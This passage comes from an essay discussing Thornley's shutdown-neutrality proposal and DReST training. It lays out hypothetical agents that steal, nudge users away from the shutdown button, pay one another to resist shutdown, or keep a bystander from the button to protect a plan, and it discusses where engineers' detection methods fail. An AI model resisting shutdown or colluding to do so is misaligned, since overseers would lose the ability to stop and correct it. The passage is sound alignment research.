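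Thornley accepts a related drawback. A neutral agent that wants money may steal instead of working, even if it expects people to shut it down for it, because theft brings in more money for any given trajectory length. But it would not pay to prevent the shutdown, so people could stop and retrain it.

Neutrality also doesn't protect against shutdown avoidance when the agent gives up nothing by avoiding it. One reader of Thornley's proposal imagined a highly persuasive agent that could finish a sentence in two equally useful ways, one of which would make its user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that a neutral agent would choose between them at random, and so would not reliably delay its shutdown. Another reader suggested that two agents might pay each other to resist shutdown, which would make resistance profitable. Thornley took this concern seriously, but expected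 that people would notice such an offer because a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide it.

### An agent that defends its plan

Another objection is that DReST might not produce neutrality in tasks that require long preparation. A reader described an agent that can choose at a certain step to stop or to continue for ten more steps. If a good result depends on earlier preparation, the agent does best to choose a length at random at the start and then plan for it. If someone standing next to the button sometimes presses it at random, they could ruin the agent's plan, so the agent has a reason to get rid of them.

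Suppose the robot can do a small job in 10 steps or a large one in 20, and DReST gives a reward of 1 for completing either. The robot tosses a coin and starts the large job, which would bring it no reward if someone stopped it at step 10. If a bystander has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it there, the robot loses 0.1 in expected reward, and would give up as much as 0.1 in reward to keep the bystander away. A truly neutral robot would not, because keeping the bystander away would not increase its reward for any given episode length. But DReST might train a robot that chooses an episode length at random and then tries to prevent anyone from cutting the episode short.

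Thornley granted the point but replied that engineers could detect this behaviour. If an agent had already decided before it reached the choice to stop or continue, its network's final outputs would strongly favour one option. Engineers could then train the network directly to give both options equal probability at that step.

This remedy works only for choices that engineers have identified as being about trajectory length. They might not recognise keeping a bystander away from the button as such a choice, and equal probabilities at the choice they did identify would not show what the robot had done earlier to protect its plan. In a MuZero-style agent, the engineers would also have to check its search visit counts, which can strongly favour one option even when the network gives both the same probability.
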